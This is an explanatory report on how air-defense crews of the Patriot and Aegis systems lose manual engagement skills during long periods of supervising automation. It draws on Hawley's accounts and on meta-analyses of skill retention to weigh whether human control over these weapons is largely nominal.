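# Skill decay among air-defense crews who rarely engage manually

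## How Patriot and Aegis crews work, and why practice matters

Skill decay is the loss of a skill after a period without use. Crews of automated air-defense systems face an unusual form of this. Their computers can find, classify and shoot at aircraft and missiles with little help, so a crew may watch screens for years without ordering a shot. The crew still has to step in when the computer picks the wrong target.

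Two American systems, Patriot and Aegis, work this way. Patriot is a land-based missile system that the US Army fielded in January 1984 to defend against aircraft. The Army later upgraded it to hit ballistic missiles, which arc up and then fall on their targets at great speed. Aegis links a warship's radar, computers and weapons. The Navy fielded it in 1983 and has since put it on more than eighty ships. Its radar can follow more than 100 targets at once, according to the US Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021).

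### The Patriot crew

Each Patriot battery has a radar, a power plant, launchers and one engagement control station, a cramped van from which soldiers run the rest. *Enhancing Fire Control Decision-Making with the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer* (Graves, Blankenbeckler and Stallings, 2017) describes the three people inside, based on training observed some years before the recent fighting.

The tactical control officer, a lieutenant or warrant officer, is in charge and usually decides whether to fire. This officer also has to protect friendly aircraft in the sector, keep talking to headquarters, and enter each new airspace order so that the computer works from current information. The tactical control assistant brings the launchers from "standby" to "operate" and presses the "engage" switch, and in a proficient crew can also do the officer's job. A communications operator, who is not strictly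 speaking an air defender, keeps the log, passes reports and reminds the other two of actions they still have to take.

The assistant is normally a sergeant, but Graves and colleagues saw specialists (a junior enlisted rank) doing the job, and in one unit a private. A battery must have at least two certified crews, and may need three to run around the clock in eight-hour shifts. The Army set October 1, 2026 as the date for merging two enlisted specialties, one for soldiers who operate the fire control station and one for soldiers who look after the launchers. Small Wars Journal's *US Army Announces Job Specialty Changes Affecting Air Defense* (2026) points out that each soldier then has to stay good at two complicated jobs.

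A tactical director and an assistant staff the battalion's control center, the Information and Coordination Central, which oversees the batteries. Drzymala, Graves and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems*, explain that the center coordinates several engagement control stations and has limited remote control over an individual battery's system. So a lieutenant at a battery rarely makes a firing decision alone. Graves and colleagues found that the rules on some missions were so restrictive that crews had to request permission and then follow a fixed procedure, rather than decide for themselves.

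### From detection to firing

Much of what outsiders know about how Patriot crews work with their automation comes from John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory with more than 35 years' experience of Army air-defense systems. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) calls his account "a mostly personal story". It deserves considerable weight as expert testimony, though that is not the same as a measurement.

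The sequence he describes starts when the radar detects an object and the computer classifies it, for example as an aircraft, a ballistic missile, or an anti-radiation missile (one that homes in on radars). The crew then adds information the radar cannot provide, including whose aircraft should be in that airspace and whether the object counts as hostile under the rules of engagement (the orders that set out when a unit may shoot). Up to this point, the two operating modes look much the same.

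Patriot's semi-automatic and automatic modes differ in how the decision to fire is made. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorize any launch, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. In either mode, the operator can abort a missile in flight, and a launcher on standby will not fire even when the system is in automatic mode. As of 2017, the Air Force, which controls the airspace, also held the authority to approve any Patriot shot.

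The automatic mode exists because ballistic missiles leave too little time for a person to work through each step. One of the contractor's engineers told Hawley that the firing logic came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear warheads at the edge of space. Anything Safeguard detected approaching was probably a warhead. Patriot operates lower down, among friendly jets and ambiguous tracks, where Hawley calls the same kind of logic brittle because it works poorly in cases its designers did not foresee. When the Army first fielded Patriot, it advised against using automatic mode. That caution faded after crews used the mode against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991.

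Hawley's main criticism of the design is that automatic mode gives the crew few points at which they can influence the computer's decision process, so they mostly either let it run or stop it.

### The Aegis watch team

A warship's crew follows and fights the battle from the combat information center, a dark room of consoles and headsets. The watch is ten or twelve people, according to Captain Pete Galluch, who commanded the Navy's Aegis training center at Dahlgren, Virginia, when the defense analyst Paul Scharre visited it for his book *Army of None*. A U.S. Navy course for Aegis crews concentrates on four posts: the tactical action officer, and the officers responsible for air threats, surface threats and ballistic missiles. Much of the work is listening. A surface warfare officer quoted in TWZ's *Red Sea Attacks Are Testing Combat Information Centers Aboard U.S. Navy Warships* described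 sailors with a different radio circuit in each ear.

Aegis's computer acts according to "doctrine", the Navy's word for sets of rules on how to treat particular kinds of target. The ship's officers and senior enlisted sailors start writing these rules months before a deployment. Only the captain can activate them, unless the captain has delegated that power in writing to the tactical action officer on watch. Scharre (2018), in *Army of None*, contrasts this with Patriot in 2003, when crews picked from a handful of modes whose rules other people had written years earlier. The decision-makers' experience also differed greatly. Galluch had eighteen years of service and had served on three other Aegis ships when he took command of a destroyer. The officer who decided to fire in the first of Patriot's two friendly-fire shootdowns in 2003 was a 22-year-old second lieutenant just out of training.

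Aegis has four settings for engagements. Galluch's team demonstrated them for Scharre on a simulator. (A firing solution is the calculation that lets the missile meet its target.)

| Setting | What the computer does | What a person must do for a shot | Time to fire in the demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Shows the radar track | Work up the firing solution and order the shot | Under a minute |
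| Semi-Auto | Produces part of the firing solution | Decide and fire | Less than half the manual time |
| Auto SM | Handles more of the process | Take a positive action before firing | No time given |
| Auto-Special | Fires at any track that fits the active rules | Nothing further, though the crew can stop it | A few heartbeats |

An operator orders each shot in Manual, Semi-Auto and Auto SM. In Auto-Special, the computer fires according to a rule the captain approved in advance. A captain can mix the settings, for example by requiring a person to act in every shot at an aircraft while letting the computer fire at cruise missiles on its own.

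Another safeguard is a physical key, which someone must insert and turn before the ship's weapons can fire. In the demonstration, the tactical action officer kept the key in the safe position even with Auto-Special active, turned it to allow the shot, and turned it back as soon as the missile had launched. Scharre was struck by how little the sailors trusted their automation. But this was a practiced team facing one simulated track at a time. Galluch acknowledged that working by hand goes well with one or two threats, but that a watch that small starts to miss things when missiles arrive from several directions during a gun battle with patrol boats.

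### Manual engagement and supervisory control

In a manual engagement, operators identify the target, decide to fire and order the shot, even if computers guide the missile. In supervisory control, the machine runs the task while a person sets its limits, watches it and intervenes when needed. There are degrees between the two. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) reproduces a ten-step scale by Thomas Sheridan, the engineer who introduced the idea of supervisory control. At step one, the computer offers no help. At step five, it carries out its suggestion if the operator approves, and at step six, it gives the operator a limited time to veto. At step ten, it acts alone and ignores the operator.

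Patriot's semi-automatic and automatic modes correspond roughly to steps five and six on the scale. They differ in what happens when a crew does nothing, either because it is inattentive or because it cannot make sense of a track. In semi-automatic mode the system does not fire, which is disastrous if the track is a real attacker, while in automatic mode it launches the missile. To prevent a wrong shot in automatic mode, the crew must notice the track, doubt the computer's label, find grounds for the doubt and act on it, all within the time the computer allows.

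A semi-automatic shot is not always a manual engagement, because Patriot has a separate setting for identification, which the crew can do themselves or leave to the computer. When the computer has found, labeled and recommended a target, an operator who approves the shot has done little of the identifying. A count of approved shots would therefore overstate how often operators practiced using their judgment.

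Supervising an air-defense system still takes skill. Drzymala and colleagues define it as the ability to understand how the mission, the system's settings and the operators' roles fit together, adjust those settings, read the displays correctly, respond to what they show, and adapt when conditions change or are new. These abilities are part of air battle management, the crew's whole work of tracking, identifying, prioritizing and engaging aircraft and missiles. On a quiet shift, a crew gets a good deal of practice reading displays and adjusting settings, but it may get none in responding to a wrong engagement.

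### Years without a shot

Air-defense crews rarely face hostile aircraft or missiles outside wars, and even in a war some units never do. Scharre counts over sixty Army Patriot batteries in the field during the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and Graves and colleagues count eleven Patriot engagements. Even if a different battery fired each time, about fifty batteries did not fire during that phase.

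Postings are also short. The fifteen serving crew members Drzymala and colleagues interviewed as operators had an average of 2.9 years' experience with Patriot, and Hawley complains that Army personnel practices move people out of air battle management before they become truly proficient. A soldier's entire time at the console can therefore fall between two wars. Such a soldier has never fired, so it is doubtful that they had a full skill to lose.

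Aegis and Patriot crews spend the years between engagements differently. Galluch told Scharre he was comfortable sailing in the Gulf for months with no active doctrine, as long as the doctrine was tested and ready. Hawley, also interviewed for *Army of None*, still thought Aegis crews were better off, because ships use the system every day around the world and get steady feedback on their performance. Deployed Patriot crews, he said, were "theoretically hot" but did little beyond monitoring their scopes. An Army general described the same problem to Hawley's laboratory as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by a minute of panic.

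That description fit crews before late 2023, but it no longer fits many of them. *Surface Sailors Level-up, Control the Air* (Sanders, 2025) reports that several Navy ships shot down hostile airborne targets after fighting broke out around the Red Sea that October. The destroyer USS Carney was among the first, and Janes quotes its captain on how the crew used and adapted Aegis against missiles and drones. A Navy officer cited in TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* put the number of surface warships in sustained combat operations at more than 30. On land, Small Wars Journal described Army air defense in June 2026 as running constant combat operations in the Middle East, with crews sent from as far away as South Korea.

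So any claim about crews who never fire now needs to specify the date and unit. The combat record is also incomplete. The figure of 30 counts ships, but only the sailors on watch when missiles arrive handle the engagement. The figure also doesn't separate shots that a person ordered from shots under Auto-Special, so a crew can have seen a lot of recent combat and still have had little practice at manual engagement.

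### The argument that human control is nominal

American rules assume that a person controls these weapons. Hawley (2017) wrote that Patriot and similar systems had operated for about twenty years under a legal requirement of "positive human control" that nobody had ever clearly defined. The statute he quotes bars federal agencies from supporting certain missile-defense command systems that could open fire "except by affirmative human decision at an appropriate level of authority." Read literally, it covers strategic defenses that strike ballistic missiles early in their flight, which Patriot does not do, so it is a better guide to the kind of decision Congress had in mind than to what a Patriot crew must do. The Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons uses the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", which the department kept when it revised the directive in 2023, as the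 think tank CNAS (2023) noted. The revised directive also calls for training and procedures suited to each system.

The common demand that a person decide does not specify how capable that person must be, or whether switching on an automatic mode hours beforehand counts as the decision. In the Aegis community's view it can, because the captain's rules express the captain's intent. In Hawley's experience with Patriot, officials declared the requirement met when there was little more than "a warm body at the system's control station."

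His writing contains the materials for an argument that such control is often empty. He never sets it out as a list, but it can be reconstructed like this:

1. Stopping or correcting a wrong engagement takes skill.
2. That skill fades when crews do not use it.
3. Supervising the automation does not use it.
4. The training available to crews does not make up for this.

Therefore human control over the weapon is largely nominal: a person is present and has the authority to intervene, but mostly lacks the ability.

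Hawley makes a strong case that intervention takes skill. The computer handles clear cases well, so people are needed for the ambiguous ones. Hawley and colleagues add that a person monitoring the system must know how it should behave, and that if anyone could specify this completely, a computer could make the corrections faster. Aborting a shot may take only a moment at the console, but it is hard to know that the shot is wrong.

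The 2005 report and *Patriot Wars* are both more tentative about whether skills fade. They say operators "may" lose proficiency as they do less hands-on work, and give the example of airline pilots who rely on their autopilots. Neither work measures the same crew before and after a period of disuse, so the premise that air-defense crews lose skills this way relies on research from outside air defense.

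Hawley's claim about supervising is more cautious than the version in the list above. He writes that the skills needed in extreme situations "are not always developed or maintained" during routine training or long spells of supervisory control, so supervision may preserve some skills, perhaps reading tracks. The 2005 report also cites a warning by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge that automated systems may be "riding on the skills" of people who once did the work by hand, in which case the problem would appear only after those people had left.

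Hawley seems to have grown more pessimistic about training. In 2005 he and his co-authors wrote that "the remedy, of course, is regular simulator sessions", although the same report cautioned that nobody can simulate a fault they do not know about. By 2017 he was describing simulator sessions as an answer people "often posed". He thought Patriot training was still too short for so complex a job, and reported that operators in tests kept having the same kind of trouble as in 2003 when events did not go as expected. These judgments, too, concern crews from before the recent fighting.

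Even if all four premises hold, the conclusion follows only if the loss of skill is large. A crew that has become a few seconds slower or somewhat less confident still controls the weapon, but less well. The argument also assumes that the crew had the skill to begin with.

Hawley's explicit claim is narrower and avoids that assumption. He writes that when a crew lacks adequate training, the weapon it supervises is in effect "fully automated". This applies equally to crews whose skills have decayed and to crews who were never properly trained, for whom refresher training would do little.

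He also doubts whether anyone knows what "adequately trained" means for people supervising a nearly autonomous weapon. In his view, humans are very poor at this job, especially at staying alert through long uneventful stretches and keeping a picture of the battle good enough to act on. This leads to the same bleak conclusion without relying on skill decay, because even a crew fresh from training could be looking at the wrong part of the screen.

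## What skill decay is and how fast it proceeds

Hawley's argument that crews lose their skills relies on evidence from other lines of work. Psychologists have studied skill loss for more than a century in typists, jugglers, soldiers, medical students and many undergraduates, and have roughly estimated how large it is.

### How researchers measure a loss

*A Comparison of Individual and Team Skill Acquisition, Retention (Decay), and Reacquisition* (Arthur, Naber and colleagues, 2025) refers to "observed decrements" in skill. The word "observed" matters because researchers can't see skill directly and must infer it from scores.

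In the usual experiment, researchers train people on a task and record how well they do at the end. The trainees then stay away from the task for a while (the retention interval) and come back for a retest. The skill loss is the difference between the two average scores.

A loss of five points means little until one knows how much scores on that test normally vary, and points on a golf test can't be compared with seconds on a resuscitation test. Researchers therefore divide the change by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely scores spread among people:

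loss in SD units = (average at retest − average at end of training) ÷ standard deviation

Suppose trainees finish a course with an average score of 80 and a standard deviation (SD) of 10, and average 75 when they return. They have lost 0.5 SD. If scores follow a normal distribution, the average returning trainee performs like someone who was at the 31st percentile of the class at graduation.

In a well-known 1998 paper, the loss after a year without practice was 1.4 SD, which means that about 92 percent of the group had scored higher before the gap than the average person did after it. *Forgetting*, a blog post about this research, quotes the paper as saying that people performed at "less than 92% of their performance level". It is easy to mistake SD units for a percentage of the skill in this way, but a loss of 1.4 SD is much worse than losing a tenth of it.

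The size of an SD also depends on how alike the trainees are. If a course brings everyone to nearly the same standard, the spread in scores is small, so a drop of a few points becomes a large loss in SD units. How much that loss matters in practice depends on the task. For an air-defense operator, half an SD might mean a second's hesitation or a misidentified aircraft.

### How a retest can hide a loss

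People also get practice during a retest, so their average score can hide skill decay. Tatel (2023), in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, imagines a golfer who returns after a long break, misses the first putt by more than two feet, and then lands the rest within six inches of the hole. The average over ten putts looks respectable, even though the golfer was rusty at the start.

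Arthur and colleagues measured the size of this effect in 81 students, who trained for five hours over two days on a computer simulation of an oil-rig disaster. Players direct helicopters, boats and rig workers to put out fires, rescue survivors and shut off valves. Each student played ten-minute missions alone and in a team of three, then returned after an average of 73 days.

The students who played alone averaged 141 points at the end of training and 86 on their first mission back. On their third attempt, in the same two-hour session, they averaged 162. Compared with the end of training, their scores were about 0.7 standard deviations lower on the first attempt and about 0.25 higher on the third. The teams initially lost about as much as the individuals and also finished above their old level.

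Scores fell by 93 points in the 10 teams that went straight into a team mission when they returned, but by only 35 points in the 17 teams whose members had each first played one mission alone. With so few teams, the exact sizes of these drops are uncertain, but it seems that ten minutes of play can mask much of two months' decay.

This creates a problem for studies of complicated tasks. As Arthur and colleagues point out, a test that captures everything such a task involves has to be long, which gives people time to relearn the task as they go. Complicated skills may therefore look more durable than they are. An air-defense exercise that lasts several hours and ends in a single overall grade would have the same weakness. The crew's performance in the first few minutes is the best guide to how it would handle a surprise attack, but the grade would combine that with its performance after relearning.

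*Resolving problems with the skill retention literature* (2024) tested how measurement affects estimates of skill loss, using 150 participants, four tasks and a one-month gap. Two of the tasks simulated air traffic control, which is closer to watching a Patriot or Aegis display than most laboratory tasks are. Different ways of measuring and analyzing performance produced different and sometimes biased estimates of skill loss, especially when people were relearning during the retest.

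Researchers can also miss a loss by scoring only speed or only accuracy, because on most tasks people can trade speed for accuracy or the reverse. Someone who feels rusty may slow down and make no more errors than before, so a test that counts only errors shows no decay. An operator who still labels every track correctly but takes twice as long may have too little time to respond to an incoming ballistic missile.

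Tatel found 41 studies with gaps of more than a week that reported both speed and accuracy. Sixteen of the apparent improvements on one measure came with a decline on the other. Accuracy also seemed to fall about 0.08 SD a month faster in studies that had asked people to be quick, or both quick and accurate, than in studies that had asked only for accuracy. Instructions are unlikely to change how fast people forget, so Tatel suspects that people balanced speed and accuracy differently after the gap.

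### The 2025 estimate

The best available figure for the rate of decay comes from *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a meta-analysis by Corey Tatel and Phillip Ackerman in *Psychological Bulletin*. It pools 1,344 effect sizes, each a change in standard deviation (SD) units, from 457 reports. On average, losses grew with each month without regular use by 0.08 SD in studies that scored accuracy and by 0.06 SD in studies that scored speed or used a mixed score. People lost half of what they had gained in training after about 6.5 months for accuracy, 13 months for speed and 11 months for mixed scores.

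According to Tatel's dissertation, an earlier version of the same analysis, Tatel, Ackerman and a team of assistants screened 20,379 abstracts and read about 3,000 texts in full. They kept studies that tested healthy adults at least a day apart on a task with a real physical component, such as resuscitation, surgery, golf, flying, shooting or following a moving target with a control stick. They left out tests in which people only recited the steps of a procedure or answered multiple-choice questions. To limit the effect of relearning, Tatel used the first trial of the retest wherever a study reported it separately.

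He then fitted a straight line to the results, with the length of the gap along one axis and the change in performance along the other:

- Accuracy: loss = 0.25 + 0.08 × months
- Speed: loss = 0.14 + 0.06 × months
- Mixed: loss = 0.58 + 0.06 × months

The first number on each line is the loss at a gap of zero months. People don't lose a quarter of an SD instantly, so this number probably reflects quick losses over the first days, which a straight line can't fit.

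The half-loss times follow from these lines. Training had improved accuracy by 1.49 SD on average, so half the gain is about 0.75 SD. The accuracy line starts with 0.25 SD already lost, and losing the other 0.5 SD takes a little over six months at 0.08 SD a month. Speed and mixed scores take longer to lose half their gains partly because training had improved them more, by 1.89 and 2.47 SD. The comparison is imperfect because most of the mixed scores came from medical and dental tasks, while the others came from a wider range.

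### How much the average conceals

Most of these studies had short gaps. Of the 493 retention intervals in Tatel's main dataset, 44 percent were shorter than a week. Only 29 were longer than six months, and 14 of those were longer than a year. He excluded two intervals, of five and ten years, from the calculation because they would have influenced the line too much. The estimate is therefore much better supported for the first few weeks than for the year or more that a crew might go without an engagement.

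Studies with similar gaps also got very different results. The length of the gap explained about 14 percent of the variation between studies in accuracy, 15 percent in mixed scores and only 5 percent in speed. With the gap accounted for, accuracy results still varied between studies with a standard deviation of 0.65. So although the line gives an average loss of 0.72 SD after six months, the loss on any particular task could plausibly be anywhere from zero to about 2 SD. For example, Arthur and colleagues note that in an earlier experiment, on a complex command-and-control simulation, individuals and teams had lost only 0.11 and 0.12 SD after eight weeks. Their oil-rig players lost about six times as much after ten weeks.

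Of the 1,352 effect sizes in Tatel's full collection, 378 showed improvement. Most of those came from gaps of a week or less, when people may still have been learning, but 122 came from longer gaps, and it is hard to see why someone would get better at a task by not doing it for that long. Tatel takes these results as a sign that relearning, changes in the balance between speed and accuracy, and unreported practice during the gap hid losses in these studies and in others. If so, the average underestimates the true loss.

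There are also some signs of publication bias, which arises when journals are more likely to print some results than others. Tatel compared published studies with theses, conference papers and technical reports. The average loss in accuracy was larger in the unpublished work (0.53 SD, against 0.35), the reverse of the usual pattern, but the difference was not statistically significant. The monthly rate followed the usual pattern, with accuracy losses growing 0.09 SD a month faster in the published studies. That is about as large as the overall rate, so the length of the gap seems to have made little difference to accuracy in the unpublished studies. Some of the largest losses also came from small studies, and one of two statistical tests for bias in the accuracy results was positive.

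Tatel concludes that the bias is unlikely to have changed the results much. One of his reasons is that people who study training programs would rather report that skills last, which would lower the published figures. This argument is reasonable for the average loss, but it gives less support to the monthly rate, which is needed to predict how a crew will perform after a year.

His choice of formula seems to matter less. Few studies reported how closely people's scores before and after the gap were related, so he had to use a formula meant for comparing two separate groups. Another 71 results calculated in other ways gave nearly the same monthly rates as his formula did, at 0.07 SD for accuracy and 0.05 SD for mixed scores.

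### Two earlier meta-analyses

The 1998 paper that *Forgetting* quotes is a meta-analysis by Winfred Arthur and colleagues. It drew on 189 data points from 53 articles and covered a wider range of skills, including memorizing nonsense syllables. It found that longer gaps went with larger losses, and Tatel gives the correlation as 0.51 (1 would be a perfect match). But the averages for successive gap lengths don't fall along a line, as the table shows. Tatel also applied the 1998 method to studies of motor skills from the same period, and the last two columns give his results for accuracy.

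| Time since training | Average loss, all skills (1998) | Data points | Average loss, motor skills (Tatel) | Data points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to a week | 1.01 SD* | 89 | 0.13 SD | 91 |
| 8–14 days | 1.52 SD | 13 | 0.75 SD | 9 |
| 15–28 days | 0.93 SD | 19 | 0.66 SD | 14 |
| 29–90 days | 0.65 SD | 33 | 0.71 SD | 67 |
| 91–180 days | 1.39 SD | 7 | 0.18 SD | 2 |
| 181–365 days | 1.03 SD | 11 | 1.12 SD | 6 |
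| Over a year | 1.27 SD | 3 | 2.51 SD | 7 |

*One to seven days. Three further data points from the day of training showed no loss.

Each row in the 1998 column comes from a different set of studies, with different tasks and different people, so the column doesn't show that people forget a great deal in two weeks and then recover most of it by the second month. Some rows also contain very few data points, and the loss of 0.18 SD for motor skills after three to six months comes from only two.

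The first row is more informative because it has about 90 data points on each side of the comparison. Within a week, people had lost about 1 SD across all the skills in the 1998 analysis but almost nothing on motor skills. Tatel attributes this difference to the artificial memory tasks in the 1998 dataset, which people forget quickly. In any case, an estimate based on motor skills may not hold for other kinds of skill.

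Wang (2010), in *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, looked only at research relevant to organizational training and found 111 effects in 35 manuscripts. The overall loss was a moderate 0.38 SD. It was 0.08 SD for gaps of less than a day and between 0.24 and 0.84 SD for longer ones. Wang found "no clear linear relationship" between the length of the gap and the loss.

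That sounds like a contradiction of the 2025 result, but I think it mostly isn't one.

In Wang's regression, which included several factors, the length of nonuse was still among the main predictors of decay. According to Tatel, no gap in Wang's data was longer than 180 days. At the 2025 rate, a six-month gap lowers performance by only about half a standard deviation, and differences between tasks could easily obscure an effect of that size.

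### What the rate would mean for an operator

Suppose an operator finishes training exactly in the middle of the class and then goes without practice. At a loss of 0.08 SD a month, the operator falls 0.48 SD in six months and performs like someone at the 32nd percentile of the just-trained group. After eighteen months the loss is 1.44 SD, which puts the operator at about the 7th percentile.

This sum uses only the monthly rate, so it covers only the further loss that follows the quick early loss. With the early loss included, Tatel's line gives a total loss of 0.72 SD after six months and 1.65 SD after eighteen, or roughly the 24th and 5th percentiles.

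The eighteen-month figure is less reliable than the six-month one. Training raised accuracy by 1.49 SD, so a total loss of 1.65 SD would leave the operator less accurate than before training. Part of this discrepancy may come from comparing averages across different sets of studies. But a linear estimate also keeps falling indefinitely, while a real skill presumably levels off. If decay slows over time, 0.08 SD a month is too low for the early months and too high for the later ones.

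Tatel also tried fitting curves. For speed and mixed scores, they fitted no better than a straight line. For accuracy they fitted better, but they implied that performance at some point rises again without practice. He reasonably rejected them as making no sense, so the choice of a straight line rests partly on his judgment and not only on the data.

The focus on motor tasks is a more serious limitation for air defense. Pressing the "engage" switch takes little skill compared with working out whether a track is hostile. Tatel's list of military tasks includes launching or guiding a missile, but nothing like identifying an ambiguous aircraft. Both older meta-analyses found greater losses on cognitive tasks than on physical ones, which suggests the estimate could be too low for judging whether a track is hostile.

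However, laboratory tasks push the average rate up. Tatel's figures imply that accuracy falls by about 0.05 SD a month on real-world tasks alone, and at a rate close to zero on the small group of military and transport tasks. At 0.05 SD a month, an operator would lose 0.9 SD in eighteen months and be at the 18th percentile instead of the 7th. The worked example therefore shows that a loss large enough to matter within a year or two is plausible, but not that any particular crew has suffered one.

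The estimate also applies only to crews without recent combat or other regular practice. An operator who ordered a shot last month has a retention interval of one month for the skills that shot required, however long ago the training course was. The interval may be much longer for skills the shot did not require, such as stopping an engagement the computer got wrong.

### Practice beyond mastery

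Trainers have long tried to reduce forgetting by having people keep practicing after they first get a task right, which psychologists call overlearning. The extra practice may improve a trainee's score little or not at all, but trainers hope it will make the skill last longer.

A standard account of skill learning, by the psychologists Paul Fitts and Michael Posner, suggests why this could work. Learners first think through the rules of a task, then apply them with fewer and fewer errors, and finally perform the task more or less automatically. Accuracy stops improving before the task becomes automatic, so a trainee can have a perfect score and still need a lot of effort to get it. Tatel thinks that some of the benefit researchers credit to overlearning may come from reaching this automatic stage. Most people don't reach it in training, but he mentions one exception, the soldier who assembles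 and disassembles a weapon until the task needs almost no thought.

Limited evidence suggests that overlearning improves retention. Tatel cites a 1992 meta-analysis by Driskell and colleagues in which it improved retention by 0.63 SD across tasks that included both factual knowledge and physical skills. The 1998 meta-analysis found little sign of a benefit, but 87 percent of its studies did not report enough detail to determine how much extra practice people had done. Wang's project also lacked this data.

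Tatel expects overlearning to matter mainly for fairly simple tasks, and this seems right for air defense too. A Patriot crew could repeat the steps for bringing a launcher from "standby" to "operate" until they became automatic. It is less clear what overlearning would mean for identifying an ambiguous track, since the next one may look different from all those the crew has practiced on.

### Why relearning is quicker than learning

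After a long break from a skill, people usually perform worse than when they stopped, but they regain the skill in less time than they took to learn it. Some of the first researchers to find this experimented on themselves. Tatel describes how Edgar Swift practiced typing for 50 days, stopped for just over two years, and then retrained for 11 days to compare the two learning curves. Another early experimenter learned to type over five months of daily practice, then tested himself after 25 years and again after 50, when he was over 80.

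The likely reason is that a person can score poorly on the first attempt and still retain some of the skill. *Two case studies of very long-term retention* (Maxcey, Shiffrin and colleagues, 2021) describes a test of Richard Atkinson, one of its co-authors, who had learned sequences of words during experiments for his dissertation. Sixty-seven years later he learned the same words again, some in their original order and some scrambled. He did not recognize them, yet he did considerably better with the original order. The result shows that learning can last for decades without the person being aware of it, but a memory test of one man can't establish how quickly a missile crew would recover.

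Psychologists have offered two main explanations for skill decay, and both allow for quick recovery. The first is that the memory of how to do something weakens when a person doesn't use it, and practice strengthens what is left. The second is that the memory is still there, but things the person has learned since interfere with retrieving it. If the second is right, decay depends on what people do during the gap in practice as well as how long it lasts.

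Fast relearning helps a crew only if it has time to relearn. The students in the oil-rig experiment exceeded their old scores within a single two-hour session, and a crew with a few hours' warning might recover much of its skill the same way. A crew whose first hostile track in two years appears without warning has to respond before it can relearn, with skills like those the students showed on their first mission after the break.

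## The skills an engagement needs, and which fade first

A crew caught by surprise after two quiet years will have kept some skills better than others. An operator might remember exactly which switch fires a missile but have forgotten how to check an aircraft's identity when the main radio link is down. An average rate of decay hides such differences, so it helps to divide an engagement into its parts and look for evidence on each. Patriot crews have described the parts, but most of the evidence on how quickly each one fades comes from other soldiers, pilots and paid volunteers.

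### What Patriot crews worry about

In a 2007 report, Hawley and Mares described effective supervisory control as soldiers, not the machine, making the final decision to fire. In an Army-sponsored study, Drzymala and colleagues defined it more broadly, to include setting up the system, reading its displays and adapting to new conditions.

They concluded that this takes six key skills. System operation means working the controls and knowing what each change does. Situational awareness means knowing what is in the airspace, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Interpretation means making sense of tracks and other data, and decision-making means weighing them to reach a conclusion. Crew resource management, a term from aviation, means making good use of all available people and resources, for instance by sharing work and checking one another. Vigilance means keeping watch for a long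 time and noticing changes.

To find out where crews fall short in these skills, the researchers interviewed 29 active-duty Patriot soldiers: fifteen operators, eight trainers, four evaluators, and two more trainers who talked the researchers through an air battle. Each soldier sorted eight cards, each naming a problem, by how much the problem could harm a mission, with a score of 8 for the most harmful.

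| Problem | Average score |
|---|---|
| Incomplete understanding of how the system works | 6.9 |
| Failure to take in and combine critical information | 5.6 |
| Poor understanding of one's own role in the battle | 5.1 |
| Attentional tunneling (fixing on one thing and neglecting the rest) | 4.8 |
| Losing track of which mode the system is in | 4.3 |
| Trouble identifying tracks | 3.8 |
| Automation bias (accepting the system's recommendation without critical thought) | 3.0 |
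| Double-hatting (managing settings and fire control at the same time) | 2.8 |

At least half of the soldiers ranked incomplete understanding of the system first. For example, an operator might know which tabs to adjust after a particular message but not how that affects the system's performance. Soldiers reported teaching themselves much of what they knew about the system, often on deployments, and needing a lot of training beyond certification to learn to interpret its behavior.

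The low score for automation bias is surprising, given how much Hawley worries about crews who defer to the computer. Most soldiers said they wouldn't simply go along with the system, because the Army had stressed the danger so heavily in training. But people who trust a computer too readily may not notice it. The warrant officers, who are the technical experts on the system, worried more about automation bias than the other soldiers did. Drzymala and colleagues suspect that people see the danger more clearly as they learn more about the system, but their groups were too small to test this.

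The skills at the top and bottom of the table may also be more closely related than they look. An operator who doesn't know how a maintenance fault affects the radar has no reason to doubt the label on a track. The researchers concluded from their interviews that automation bias can come from lacking this kind of knowledge as well as from uncritical habits. If so, training operators to be skeptical won't help much unless they also know enough about the system to tell when to doubt it.

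These rankings come from air defense, but they order problems by harm, not by how quickly the skills involved fade. A very harmful problem can involve a skill that lasts for years. The interviews also took place before the fighting that began in late 2023, and soldiers who have since defended against real attacks might sort the cards differently.

### Long procedures, isolated facts and working knowledge

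*The Training, Retention, and Assessment of Digital Skills* (Goodwin, 2006), a review for the US Army of research on skill loss, distinguishes continuous tasks, such as steering an aircraft, from discrete procedures with a beginning and an end, such as starting its engines. Pilots who stop flying lose almost none of their ability to maneuver over months or even years, but their memory of cockpit procedures can decline to an unsafe level within weeks or months, which is why they use checklists.

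Soldiers forget long procedures especially quickly. In a 1979 survey of field artillery tasks that Goodwin cites, only 20 percent of soldiers could still perform tasks of twelve or more steps after a year. People also retain tasks well if they have to recall fewer than eight items, such as names or locations, but lose them quickly if they have to recall more.

Most of a Patriot operator's manual tasks are discrete. Pressing the "engage" switch is a single action, prompted by what the display shows. Reconfiguring the system after a fault, or falling back on a second way of identifying aircraft, takes more steps and comes up less often. If operators lose skills in the same order as the pilots and gunners, they would forget the long, rare procedures first and how to use the switch last.

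Army command software is a closer comparison because soldiers operate it through menus and settings on a screen. Goodwin describes a 1999 experiment with a digital map and messaging system for tank crews. Thirty days after training, proficiency had fallen by 52 percent for drawing and sending map overlays and by 23 percent for sending text reports.

Goodwin, Dyer and colleagues (2007) later found a smaller loss over a longer gap in *The Training and Retention of Selected FBCB2 Operator Skills*. They tested 54 infantry captains after a two-day course on the system that replaced the one the tank crews had used, and again after eight weeks without using the software. The captains' average score on a hands-on test of 13 tasks fell from 72 percent to 62 percent. Scores dropped by 20 points or more for creating a route or an address group, but fell only slightly for writing and sending a free-text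 message.

Nearly three quarters of these captains had used the system in a combat theater before the course. The test had no time limit, and some captains used the software's help function. An operator working from memory against an incoming missile would probably show a larger loss of skill.

The evidence on judgment, which matters more in air defense than menus do, seems to conflict. Both older meta-analyses found that people lose cognitive skills faster than physical ones. But Goodwin cites a 1999 review in which decision skills and job knowledge generally declined by less than 20 percent over two years. He also cites a study of Israeli antitank missile operators whose knowledge of their procedures didn't decline for more than twelve months.

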